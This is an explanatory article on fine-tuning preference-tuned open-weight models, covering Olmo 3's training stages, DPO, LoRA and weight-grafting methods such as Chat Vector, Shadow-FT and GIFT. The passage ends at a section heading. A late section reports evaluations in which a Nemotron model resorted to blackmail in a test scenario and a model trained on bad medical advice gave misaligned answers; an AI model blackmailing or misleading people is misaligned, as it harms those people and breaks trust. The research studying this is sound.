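# Fine-tuning a preference-tuned open-weight model: what is inherited and what cannot be verified

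## The training stages behind a released open-weight model

An open-weight model is a language model whose numerical parameters, or weights, anyone can download, whether or not the developer also publishes the data and code used to produce them. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma are well-known families. Companies and researchers often download such a model and train it further on material from one field, such as law, medicine or programming, which costs far less than training a model from scratch. This further training is called fine-tuning. The original model is called the parent, and the resulting model is called the derivative. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) puts uploads to the public repository Hugging Face at one to two thousand models a day.

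Many parent models have already been trained to follow instructions, and then to favour the kind of answer that ranked higher when judged by people, by another model or against a list of written principles. The second step is called preference tuning, and developers usually release the result under a label like "instruct" or "chat". Anyone who fine-tunes such a model inherits the developer's choices about tone, refusals and what counts as a good answer, generally without seeing the training data behind them.

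### One model, stage by stage

Few developers publish enough for an outsider to trace those choices, but the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, does. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) came with the weights, the training data, the logs and thousands of checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved during training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) came with the same materials for the next generation of models, which have 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Outsiders can follow the Olmo 3 recipe from end to end, but other developers' recipes differ, and Olmo 3 trailed the best open-weight models of its size on many benchmarks even when it came out.

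In pretraining, the first stage, the model is trained on a large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Olmo 3's text contained 5.9 trillion tokens. About three quarters of it was web pages, and most of the rest was academic PDFs, code and mathematical pages. The developers held back question-and-answer and chat data at this stage. Pretraining uses over 90% of the computing and produces a model that continues text, which is different from answering a question.

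Mid-training continues the same next-token training on a much smaller and more selective dataset, here 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and question-answer pairs. It raised the 7-billion-parameter model's composite mathematics score from 23.5 to 59.8 and its code score from 19.8 to 31.9. Roughly 14% of the mid-training tokens were instruction data or "thinking traces", which are reasoning written out step by step before an answer. When Ettinger and colleagues trained on a version of the mix without them, keeping the total number of tokens constant, every measure they tracked was lower. A final stage of training on long documents then raised the amount of text the model can handle at once from 8,192 to 65,536 tokens, but made it somewhat worse at mathematics. The result is the pretrained checkpoint, though Olmo's had already been trained on some 14 billion tokens of the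 material people associate with later stages.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce desired responses to prompts. The SFT data for Olmo 3 Think, the version that reasons at length before answering, contained about 2.3 million examples covering mathematics, code, chat, safety and precise instructions. Other language models generated the reasoning. Alibaba's QwQ-32B supplied much of it for mathematics and code, and DeepSeek R1 supplied it for chat and safety. A model trained this way can pick up traits of the models that generated its data, so the developers removed responses that mentioned other model developers, along with reasoning that reflected Chinese political values.

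Preference tuning uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as better. For Olmo 3 Think, nobody judged which answer was better. Ettinger and colleagues took the better answer from Qwen3 32B and the worse one from Qwen3 0.6B, a model about fifty times smaller, on the assumption that the gap in ability would show. They then trained on 200,000 such prompts with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method explained below. One of their experiments shows that the useful signal is in the contrast between the two answers. A 7-billion-parameter development checkpoint averaged 70.3 on a set of benchmarks. Training it further to imitate the better answers alone lowered the average to 64.5, while training it on the contrast raised the average to 72.9.

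The "preference" in this model is therefore whatever distinguishes a large Qwen's answers from a small one's. Length is part of that difference, since the larger model writes longer answers, and training on such pairs makes a model wordier. To counteract this, the developers capped the length gap in chat pairs at 100 tokens for Olmo 3 Instruct, the related model that answers without long reasoning.

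The last stage is reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The model writes a group of answers to one prompt, each answer is scored, and the update makes answers that score above the group's average more likely. A program compares mathematical results with a known answer, runs tests on code, and checks whether responses to instructions meet each stated constraint. Olmo 3 Think used about 105,000 prompts. Some were open-ended chat, which a program cannot check, so Qwen3 32B scored those answers from 0 to 1. Reinforcement learning with "verifiable" rewards can therefore also train a model toward another model's preferences.

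Ettinger and colleagues report scores for the 32-billion Think model after each stage:

| Benchmark | After SFT | After DPO | After RL | After longer RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 |
| IFBench (precise instructions, held out) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat, scored by a model) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |
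| PopQA (factual recall) | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 |
| Safety | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 |

The stages partly undo one another. Preference tuning raised the chat score by more than nine points, and the longer run of reinforcement learning erased that gain. The instruction-following score dipped under preference tuning, then rose well above its starting level. These changes are larger than the noise, which the developers put at around one point on AlpacaEval and IFEval. Someone who downloads only the last checkpoint gets the net result and can't see how each stage changed the scores.

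A model's training can also start from another model partway through its stages. Olmo 3 Instruct started from the Think model after SFT rather than from the pretrained checkpoint, because in a 7-billion-parameter trial this raised the average score from 44.5 to 47.8, and its answers were still short, with no sign of the Think training.

### The objective behind preference tuning

Methods of preference tuning differ in their machinery, but a good many of them aim at the same target, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state as

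$$\text{choose }\theta\text{ to maximise}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is a response, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability of that response under the model being trained, which has parameters $\theta$. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts and the model's own responses. The reward $r(x,y)$ scores how good the response is. In the older form of the method, this score comes from a separate reward model fitted to people's comparisons of responses. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, usually the SFT checkpoint. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the two models' probabilities differ and is zero when they are identical. The positive number $\beta$ sets how strongly that difference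 is penalized.

This stage trains the model to earn high reward, with a penalty for moving far from its starting point. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and without the penalty the trained model tends to collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

The problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

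The best model $\pi^*$ multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by a factor that grows with the reward. Dividing by $Z(x)$, the sum of those products over all possible responses, makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the reference model finds two answers equally likely and one earns a reward higher by 1. The better answer ends up about 7 times as likely as the other with $\beta=0.5$, and about 22,000 times as likely with $\beta=0.1$. An answer that the reference model would never give stays at zero probability whatever its reward, so in this idealised picture preference tuning reweights responses that the earlier stages made possible.

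Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, because it runs over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues got around this by solving the equation for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

They then put this into the Bradley–Terry model, a standard account of pairwise choice, in which the probability of preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Both answers belong to the same prompt, so the $Z(x)$ terms are identical and cancel. What remains of each reward is a score, $s(y)=\beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$, which is positive when the model in training finds an answer likelier than the reference model does. The DPO loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, compares the scores of the two answers:

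$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(s(y_w)-s(y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The preferred answer is $y_w$, the rejected one is $y_l$, the average $\mathbb{E}$ now runs over a fixed set of such pairs, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, each measured against the reference model, and gives the most weight to pairs the model currently ranks in the wrong order. There is no separate reward model and no sampling during training. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that the penalty for drifting is still present, implicit in the use of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Olmo 3 uses a variant that divides each of the two terms by the length of its answer.

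When someone runs their own preference tuning on a tuned parent, the parent normally becomes $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and the penalty then keeps the derivative's behavior close to the parent's. Someone with the checkpoints from both before and after the parent's preference tuning could compute the log-ratio $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ for any answer, and so estimate what that tuning rewarded, up to scale and a term that depends only on the prompt. They could not compute this ratio from the later checkpoint alone.

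The formula describes only the ideal end of one stage, not a whole released model. Real runs stop early because scores peak and then fall. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning also dropped the divergence penalty, so the final checkpoint can move further than the formula would suggest.

### What a fine-tuner can do with the download

A fine-tuner has to decide which weights to change and what to train them on. The obvious choice is to change all the weights, which is called full fine-tuning. *Why Steering Works* (2026) treats this as the limiting case of updating a chosen part of the network.

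The usual cheaper choice is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. A model's weights sit in large matrices. LoRA leaves each original matrix $W_0$ alone and learns a small addition to it,

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

where $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. (This $r$ is the rank, a whole number, and has nothing to do with the reward.) The saving comes from keeping $r$ far smaller than $d$ or $k$. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and a rank of 8, the two small matrices hold 65,536 numbers against nearly 16.8 million in the original, or 0.4%. Memory falls too, since common training methods store two running averages for every weight they update. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) puts the cost at three times the memory of the weights alone, and with LoRA that multiple applies only to the small matrices.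 The bet behind the method, set out in *LoRA* (2021), is that the change a model needs for a new task is simple enough to fit into so few numbers.

$B$ usually starts at zero, so at the first step the derivative behaves exactly like its parent. *BaLoRA* (2026) notes that after training, the fine-tuner can add $BA$ into $W_0$ and release an ordinary-looking model that needs no extra computation to run. LoRA leaves the original weights untouched, but this does not guarantee that the parent's behaviour is preserved, because the model's behaviour depends on the sum $W_0 + BA$.

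One option is continued pretraining, which means more next-token prediction on raw text from the target field, such as judgments or medical papers. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) calls this domain-adaptive pretraining and describes it as part of the standard approach to adaptation. Other options are SFT on questions and answers from the field and a further round of preference tuning. Domain reinforcement learning repeats the last of Olmo's stages with tasks from the field. It suits programming, where tests can score an answer. A legal memo or a clinical note mostly needs a person or a judging model to score it, so the training also reflects the judge's preferences.

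Starting from a tuned parent means inheriting somebody else's choices, but it saves a firm from repeating the stages after pretraining. Computing is a smaller part of that saving than one might think. Olmo 3 Think 32B took about 56 days on 1,024 high-end processors, at a cost the developers put at $2.75 million, and only around nine of those days went on the stages after pretraining. The millions of examples and the trial and error are harder to reproduce, since the developers ran each of those stages several times to find settings that worked. A tuned parent can also already reason at length and use tools. Olmo 3 Instruct's SFT data included some 228,000 examples of tool use alone, and a firm that began from the pretrained checkpoint would have to teach all that again. The developers of the Thomson legal model, which has its own section below, chose a tuned parent. Sometimes there is no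 choice because the developer never released a pretrained checkpoint, as with Qwen 3 32B.

### Two meanings of "base"

The word "base" is ambiguous. It often means a checkpoint from before instruction and preference tuning. Karouzos and colleagues define "Base" as the pretrained model before alignment, and the Allen Institute uses the word the same way in the name Olmo 3 Base. But people also use it for whatever model training starts from. Rafailov and colleagues call $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the "base reference policy", although that model has already been through SFT. A firm that says it built on a "base model" may therefore have started from either kind. From here on, "pretrained checkpoint" means the untuned kind, "preference-tuned checkpoint" means the instruct or chat kind, and "parent" means the starting point, whichever kind it was.

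### Three grades of knowledge

A fine-tuner can learn some things about a parent model by testing it. Anyone can download Olmo 3.1 Think, run the IFEval prompts and see whether it scores near 93.8. But a test covers only the prompts somebody thought to try. If the model behaves differently on a rare input pattern, tests that leave the pattern out won't show it.

A person can recover other facts from the weights without running any prompts. Suppose a company merges a LoRA addition into a parent model and publishes the result. Subtracting the parent's matrices from the derivative's recovers the addition, $BA$, up to rounding. The rank of that difference indicates how large an addition the company trained and which layers it changed. This requires both sets of weights, and it doesn't reveal which examples the company trained on.

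Only the developer's records can settle the rest. For example, the fact that Olmo 3's rejected answers came from Qwen3 0.6B can't be inferred from benchmark scores, and a different set of pairs might have produced much the same model. Even a very open developer's records have weaknesses. The pretraining mixes that the Allen Institute released are reconstructions of the data sampled during the actual runs, and its staff chose some final checkpoints partly by what they call a "vibe test", an informal look at how the model answers. Most fine-tuners have far less information. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), which announces two open-weight models that the company offers for fine-tuning, mentions a supervised stage and a reinforcement-learning stage but does not describe the data used in either.

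## Starting from the pretrained or the preference-tuned checkpoint

If a model family includes both a pretrained and a preference-tuned checkpoint, a fine-tuner can make a specialised assistant in three ways. Direct training continues from the tuned checkpoint. Retuning trains the pretrained checkpoint on the domain material, then repeats the instruction tuning and ideally the preference tuning. Grafting also trains the pretrained checkpoint on the domain material, but then adds the resulting change in each weight to the tuned checkpoint, so the fine-tuner doesn't have to repeat the later tuning stages.

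Direct training needs only one download, and the developers of the Thomson legal model used it for continued pretraining. However, the new training may overwrite the behaviour the fine-tuner wanted to inherit. Retuning avoids this risk but needs instruction data, which developers rarely release. *Balancing Continuous Pre-Training and Instruction Fine-Tuning* (Jindal, Badrinath and colleagues, 2024), an early comparison of the different starting points, reports that Meta used 10 million hand-annotated examples for Llama 3.

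### What continued pretraining does to each checkpoint

Jindal and colleagues collected about two million news articles published between December 2023 and September 2024, too recent to be in the Llama models' training data. They trained the pretrained and tuned checkpoints of Llama 3 8B on up to a billion tokens of these articles and tested them on nine general benchmarks. The tuned checkpoint's average fell from 62.9 to 60.3 after 100 million tokens, 59.4 after 500 million and 58.0 after a billion. The pretrained checkpoint's average barely changed, from 51.6 to 51.4.

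Most of the damage was to instruction following. Direct training cut the tuned checkpoint's score from 35.3 to 22.6 on the strictest IFEval measure, which counts a prompt only if the model meets every stated constraint. The score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, rose slightly, from 63.8 to 65.5. When Jindal and colleagues instead trained the pretrained checkpoint and added the weight difference between Meta's two original checkpoints, the average was 63.1 and the strict IFEval score was 37.5, both a little above the original tuned model's scores.

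Grade-school mathematics was an exception. Under a scoring rule that accepts only answers in the prescribed format, the grafted model scored 49.5, compared with 55.4 for direct training and 75.0 for the untouched model. Under a looser rule, the grafted model scored 73.2 and direct training 68.0. The grafted model could evidently still solve the problems but often gave its answers in the wrong format.

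Jindal and colleagues recommend retuning as a way to keep both knowledge and instruction following, but they report scores only for the grafted model as a stand-in, not for a model they retuned. The nine benchmarks measure what each model kept, but none tests knowledge of the news articles, so the scores give little evidence of what each model learned.

### How much models forget

An average can hide forgetting, since a model that loses fifty facts and gains fifty others scores the same as before. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, compared answers question by question instead, for almost 30 combinations of model and training, on 12 benchmarks. They counted the share $F$ of questions that a model answered correctly before a training stage and incorrectly after it, and subtracted what lucky guessing would produce:

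$$F_{\text{true}}=\max\!\left(F-\frac{1-a_{\text{before}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{after}}),\;0\right)$$

Here $a$ is the accuracy and $k$ is the number of options per question. The fraction estimates how many of the earlier model's correct answers were guesses, and the last factor estimates how often the later model gets such a question wrong. With four options and accuracy falling from 80% to 70%, guessing accounts for 2 percentage points of the apparent forgetting.

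Continued pretraining on a domain, such as the runs that turned Qwen2.5 into Qwen2.5-Coder and Qwen2.5-Math, caused low to moderate forgetting across subjects. The mathematics models forgot more, and larger models forgot less. Instruction tuning also caused low to moderate forgetting, concentrated in culture and general knowledge, while mathematics improved. The continued-pretraining runs all began from pretrained checkpoints. Their results fit the flat line that Jindal and colleagues found for pretrained Llama, but they don't show that a tuned model would forget as little if trained on raw text.

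Some of this "forgetting" is a failure to answer in the expected format. Harmon and colleagues describe a coding model that answered a question about who was president of the US and then went on to write code, often with more answers in the code. Such models seemed to have forgotten a great deal when prompted like a chatbot, but much less when the prompt included worked examples of the format. A fine-tuner who sees a benchmark score drop after training should probably read some of the outputs before concluding that the model has lost the knowledge.

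A common remedy is replay, which mixes general text back into the domain training. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites a finding by Kotha and Liang that replay can even help on the target task, making training up to 2.06 times as data-efficient. But it also reports from its own experiments that models trained on the domain data during pretraining kept their advantage at every level of replay tried in later training. Someone who downloads a finished checkpoint can't add domain data to its pretraining, whichever of the three routes they take.

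### One sum, two descriptions

The difference that Jindal and colleagues computed by subtraction was already called a chat vector. In *Chat Vector*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2023) had trained the pretrained Llama 2 13B on 3.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese, then added the difference between Meta's chat checkpoint and its pretrained one. They wanted a chat model in a new language without a new round of preference tuning.

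GPT-4 scored answers from all three routes to 80 translated questions on a scale of 0 to 10. Grafting scored 7.03. Retuning on about 80,000 prompts with responses written by GPT-4 scored 6.13, and direct training followed by the same fine-tuning scored 6.46. Adding the chat vector to the retuned model raised its score to 7.37. On a separate model, Chinese-LLaMA 13B, retuning scored higher than grafting, at 7.58 to 7.07. For the Traditional Chinese model, retuning used only SFT, while the chat vector included the effects of Meta's preference tuning, so the comparison was partly between two sets of tuning data.

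Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Shadow-FT*, describe the operation from the other end. They fine-tune the pretrained checkpoint, work out how each weight changed, and add those changes to the tuned checkpoint. Write $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ for the pretrained weights, $\theta_{\text{tuned}}$ for the tuned ones and $\Delta$ for the change that domain training makes to the pretrained weights. Chat Vector computes the left-hand side below and Shadow-FT the right:

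$$(\theta_{\text{pre}}+\Delta)+(\theta_{\text{tuned}}-\theta_{\text{pre}})=\theta_{\text{tuned}}+\Delta$$

The pretrained weights cancel, so Chat Vector and Shadow-FT produce the same model given the same $\Delta$. This holds for full-weight training, and for LoRA once $\Delta = BA$ is merged in. The methods differ in the data used to learn $\Delta$. Chat Vector uses billions of tokens of raw text, while Shadow-FT uses a few thousand prompts and responses.

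Suppose a model has only two weights. The pretrained checkpoint is (1.0, 2.0) and the tuned one is (1.3, 1.9), so tuning added (0.3, −0.1). Domain training moves the pretrained checkpoint to (1.1, 2.5), so $\Delta$ is (0.1, 0.5). Chat Vector adds (0.3, −0.1) to (1.1, 2.5), Shadow-FT adds (0.1, 0.5) to (1.3, 1.9), and both arrive at (1.4, 2.4).

Although weight changes always add, their effects on behaviour may not. Suppose this model's output is the product of its two weights. Domain training raised the pretrained checkpoint's output from 2.00 to 2.75, a gain of 0.75. The same $\Delta$ raises the tuned checkpoint's output from 2.47 to 3.36, a gain of 0.89. The extra 0.14 comes from multiplying the preference-tuning changes by the domain-training changes. Real networks combine weights in this way through many layers, so an update learned on one checkpoint has a somewhat different effect on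 another. When both sets of changes are small, their products are smaller still, and the difference may not matter.

This is why grafting needs two checkpoints with the same architecture and fairly similar weights. Wu and colleagues measure the similarity with

$$\sigma=\frac{\sum|W_{\text{pre}}-W_{\text{tuned}}|}{\sum|W_{\text{pre}}|+\sum|W_{\text{tuned}}|}$$

which is 0 for identical matrices. It averaged 0.016 for Llama 3.1 8B and stayed below 0.03 for the pairs they studied. That is encouraging, but only up to a point. A difference of this size is also all that separates a model that continues text from one that answers questions, so a low $\sigma$ can't guarantee that an added update will be harmless.

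Transferring tuning between neighbouring versions of a family also works to a degree, though the evidence conflicts. Jindal and colleagues added Llama 3's tuning difference to the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B and got an average of 62.0, compared with 64.4 for Meta's own tuned Llama 3.1. Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues, in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, report that the same transfer raised IFEval accuracy by 46.9% and surpassed Meta's tuned model. Differences in how the two groups ran their evaluations could explain the conflict, but this isn't settled. With Qwen models of 1.5 billion parameters, Jindal and colleagues found that tuning transferred from the neighbouring version hardly helped.

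### Small datasets and strong parents

Wu and colleagues tested grafting by training on 2,000 examples from a public instruction dataset and evaluating on 19 benchmarks of mathematics, code and knowledge. Direct training lowered the average score of all three Qwen3 models they tried. Grafting raised the average of all seven models in their main comparison, by between 0.5 and 1.4 points over the unmodified tuned checkpoint. These gains are modest, and it is more striking how easily direct training did harm. When they trained Qwen3 8B directly on 2,000 coding examples with LoRA, its average on three coding benchmarks fell from 72.7 to 67.4. The grafted version scored 73.5.

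Wu and colleagues looked for the cause in the training curves. At the first step, the tuned checkpoint's loss was 22.6% higher than the pretrained one's, and its gradient, which sets the size of the update, was 3.25 times as large. They attribute this to resistance from the instruction-following the model had already learned. A simpler explanation may be that the tuned model has its own way of writing answers, developed over an expensive series of training stages, and the small dataset pulls it towards a different and perhaps worse one.

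Grafting can also do harm. In *GIFT*, Ruan, Du and colleagues (2026) applied plain Shadow-FT to Qwen2.5 at six sizes, using 2,000 worked mathematics solutions. At every size, the grafted model scored below the untouched tuned model, from 9.8 against 18.3 at 1.5 billion parameters to 48.2 against 50.6 at 32 billion. They averaged scores over 16 randomly sampled answers to each problem. They note that random sampling magnifies the damage from fine-tuning, but many people use these models that way.

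GIFT, short for Guided Fine-Tuning and Transfer, changes how the update is learned. Before training, the tuned checkpoint processes every example and assigns a probability $q_t$ to each token of the reference answer. Fine-tuning of the pretrained checkpoint then weights each token's loss by that probability:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GIFT}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t q_t\big(-\log p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

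Here $p$ is the probability under the model in training, $x$ is the prompt and $y_t$ is the token at position $t$. GIFT gives little weight to tokens to which the tuned checkpoint assigns low probability, reducing their share of the training signal from 79.7% in ordinary fine-tuning to 29.6%. GIFT then adds the learned LoRA update to the tuned checkpoint, as in Shadow-FT. Computing the probabilities for 2,000 examples took about two minutes on one consumer graphics card.

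The table sets the routes side by side. Each row uses its own benchmarks, so the scores are comparable only within a row.

| Study | Parent and new data | Untouched tuned model | Direct training | Plain grafting | GIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jindal and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, 1 billion tokens of news | 62.9 | 58.0 | 63.1 | – |
| Wu and colleagues | Qwen3 4B, 2,000 instruction examples | 68.0 | 65.7 | 69.4 | – |
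| Wu and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, 2,000 instruction examples | 54.8 | 56.0 | 56.2 | – |
| Ruan and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B, 2,000 mathematics solutions | 41.3 | 21.2 | 38.0 | 42.9 |
| Ruan and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, 2,000 mathematics solutions | 16.8 | 8.9 | 18.0 | 22.0 |
| Ruan and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, 10,000 medical questions | 62.6 | 57.3 | 65.1 | 68.8 |

The medical row averages three tests, and their results differ. Direct training on questions from MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice medical exam questions, raised the score on MedMCQA's own test questions from 57.4 to 57.9 but lowered the score on the medical part of MMLU from 75.1 to 64.0. Someone who tested only on MedMCQA would have seen the small gain and missed the drop.

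GIFT scored 60.2 on MedMCQA, above every other method, so its weighting did no visible harm there. The weighting might still suppress facts that are new to the model, because the model would assign those tokens a low probability. A corpus full of unfamiliar drug names or local procedures would be a harder test of this than multiple-choice questions.

### At which stage to learn the update

All these comparisons take the update from a checkpoint that precedes instruction tuning. In *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) asked whether that matters or whether any earlier checkpoint would work. They used synthetic documents, which are thousands of invented articles and reports that researchers write to change what a model believes or how it behaves. Training a tuned model directly on such documents tends to damage unrelated beliefs. The untouched Qwen3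 14B assigned a 1% probability to Harry Potter being a real person, compared with 55% after direct training and 25% in the grafted version.

Nutter and colleagues trained the same animal-welfare behaviour into four published checkpoints of Olmo 3 32B: the one before instruction tuning, the one after SFT, the one after DPO and the final one. They then applied each update to the checkpoints in that branch of the family. One of their measures was how firmly a model prefers one item to another across a fixed set of 500. The final Instruct checkpoint scored 61.3 without an update and 63.4 with the update learned from the checkpoint before instruction tuning. With the three later updates, including the one learned straight after SFT, its score dropped sharply, to between 31.9 and 44.2.

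The grafted model also showed the intended behaviour less strongly, scoring 42.4 on a 100-point scale, against 57.0 for direct training of the final checkpoint. Some of the graft's benefit may therefore come from the model having learned less. But in a separate test with false facts, Nutter and colleagues stopped direct training early, when it had instilled the beliefs about as strongly as the graft had, and found that the damage had already occurred.

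The study also included a real retuning, which most of these studies leave out. The pretrained Qwen3 14B was trained on the synthetic documents and then on 200,000 examples of instruction and capability training. This retuned model scored 92% on grade-school mathematics, compared with 65% for the graft and 3% for direct training. It also showed almost no false belief in unrelated made-up entities, while grafting avoided only about a third of the damage that direct training caused. Retuning may well be better for a fine-tuner with the budget and data. However, the experiment covered only one behaviour, and its tuning stage was far smaller than a commercial developer's.

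Retuning also has a drawback, because the later stages can weaken the effects of the domain training. Nutter and colleagues examined a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model that other researchers had trained on documents describing good values before its instruction tuning. In a test scenario where the model can resort to blackmail, it did so 0% of the time before instruction tuning and 31.5% of the time after SFT, not far below the 37% of a comparison model that never saw the documents. When they added the update from the document training to the comparison model after SFT, so that no later training altered it, the rate was 1.2%.

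Data format matters too, since Nutter and colleagues saw weak transfer only with chat-format data. When they trained Qwen3 14B directly on conversations containing bad medical advice, it gave misaligned answers to 15.0% of unrelated questions. The grafted model did so 0.13% of the time, and reached a similar rate only when they multiplied the update by three. Shadow-FT and GIFT also graft chat-format updates, but they get gains at normal strength. Perhaps a small improvement in mathematics needs less of the update to transfer than a change of persona does, though nobody has shown this.

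### Drilling reports, and how strongly to apply an update

A recent test comes closer to what a company would do. Guerra, Paes and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Full-Weight LoRA with Domain and Task Adapter Scaling for Question Answering*, used about 17,000 private reports on oil-well drilling, written in Portuguese and full of trade abbreviations. They ran continued pretraining with LoRA on Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, either directly on the tuned checkpoint or on the pretrained one followed by a graft, and tested the models with questions about drilling reports. Grafting beat direct training for both models at every point they checked. At full strength, direct training left both models worse than no further training would have.

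Guerra and colleagues also varied the strength of the grafted update by multiplying it by a number $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 1. For Qwen, BERTScore rose from 68.8 at full strength to 71.9 at $\lambda=0.3$, and for Llama from 63.2 to 68.5 at $\lambda=0.4$. At full strength, the Qwen graft was no better than the untouched model. BERTScore measures how close an answer is in meaning to a reference answer, but does not measure whether a depth or a date is right. They also chose the best checkpoints and strengths on the test questions, so the peak scores are probably slightly inflated.

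With $T=\theta_{\text{tuned}}-\theta_{\text{pre}}$ for the developer's tuning, many of these recipes are versions of one formula:

$$\theta_{\text{pre}}+\lambda\Delta+\mu T$$

Chat Vector and Shadow-FT set both multipliers to 1. Guerra and colleagues lower $\lambda$ and keep $\mu$ at 1. In one of Huang and colleagues' trials, halving $\mu$ sharply reduced the score of the Chinese-LLaMA graft, from 7.07 to 4.61, but halving it made almost no difference when the model had already had its own fine-tuning.

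The formula also covers averaging two finished models. *Soro* (2026) describes a Tajik chat model made by retuning, with continued pretraining followed by instruction tuning that took less than 16 hours for each of two model sizes. The developers then averaged their model's weights with those of Google's tuned Gemma 3 in an 80:20 ratio. This gives $\lambda=0.8$ and $\mu=0.2$, with their own instruction tuning included in $\Delta$. They found that this ratio worked best at both sizes and that the Gemma share recovered some general ability.

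Averaging doesn't always help. When Harmon and colleagues blended Qwen2.5 7B's coding model with its pretrained parent, even a small share of the parent lowered the scores. Blending OpenThinker3, a reasoning model, with the tuned Qwen it came from produced repeated words and often no final answer. Harmon and colleagues suspect the weights had drifted too far apart. A setting that suits one model may not suit another, so the multipliers should be tuned on held-out questions.

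### Choosing by the number of examples

Practitioners often recommend starting from the tuned checkpoint if you have a few hundred examples and from the pretrained one if you have thousands. This is reasonable, since a small dataset can't teach a model to hold a conversation and a large one might, but it assumes that the fine-tuner has to deploy the model they trained. In the Hugging Face forum thread *Finetuning on base or instruct model?*, one user worries that the developer's instruction data will interfere with their own prompt format. A reply cites Shadow-FT and suggests tuning the pretrained checkpoint, then applying the resulting weight changes to the tuned one. This advice fits the evidence better than a threshold on dataset size, though the Qwen2.5 results show that it isn't always safe to follow.

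The number of training examples predicts rather little about the result. Guerra and colleagues trained the tuned Qwen2.5 7B directly on about 320 drilling questions with answers, and its score rose from about 69 to 74.7, higher than any of their grafts of raw text reached. When Ruan and colleagues trained the same model directly on 2,000 mathematics solutions, its score roughly halved. Among models trained on much larger reasoning datasets, Harmon and colleagues found consistently high forgetting after narrow coding data and low to moderate forgetting after a broader mix.

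The parent's existing ability seems to matter more. Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 Vision 11B directly on 10,000 questions about charts, a task it did badly, and its score rose from 22.1 to 74.4. Grafting gave 74.1. The parent had little skill on that test to lose, so the starting point hardly mattered. Direct training causes the worst losses when a strong tuned model is trained on a small set of answers no better than its own, or on a large amount of raw text. For a few hundred well-made questions in the exact format of the final task, direct training is a sensible first attempt, provided the fine-tuner also tests abilities outside the task. For raw domain text, grafting or retuning has worked better.

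### When there is no pretrained checkpoint

Both alternatives to direct training start from the pretrained checkpoint, so they work only if the developer has published it. Jindal and colleagues call this the main limitation of their method. For a model like Qwen 3 32B, released only in tuned form, a fine-tuner can't produce $\Delta$ from the pretrained checkpoint or compute $T$. Judging by the Olmo results, an intermediate SFT checkpoint would not be a good substitute.

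Such a fine-tuner can still apply the update at less than full strength after direct training. When researchers did this in the drilling study, Qwen2.5 scored above its untouched version on average, while Llama 3.1 remained slightly below its own.

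## How preferences learned on one domain behave on another

Developers usually tune preferences on general chat, mathematics and code. A fine-tuner working in law or medicine relies on those preferences also holding for contracts and case notes. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou, 2025) gives evidence both for and against this assumption. The study used GPT-4o to infer why people had preferred one chatbot answer to another in 18,319 comparisons. It found that 21 broad categories, such as clarity, thoroughness and humour, covered over 89% of the distinct reasons. But how common each reason was, and what it meant, depended on the topic. People asking about computing hardly ever rewarded humour, and for them "concise" often meant short code.

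### Three pairs of domains

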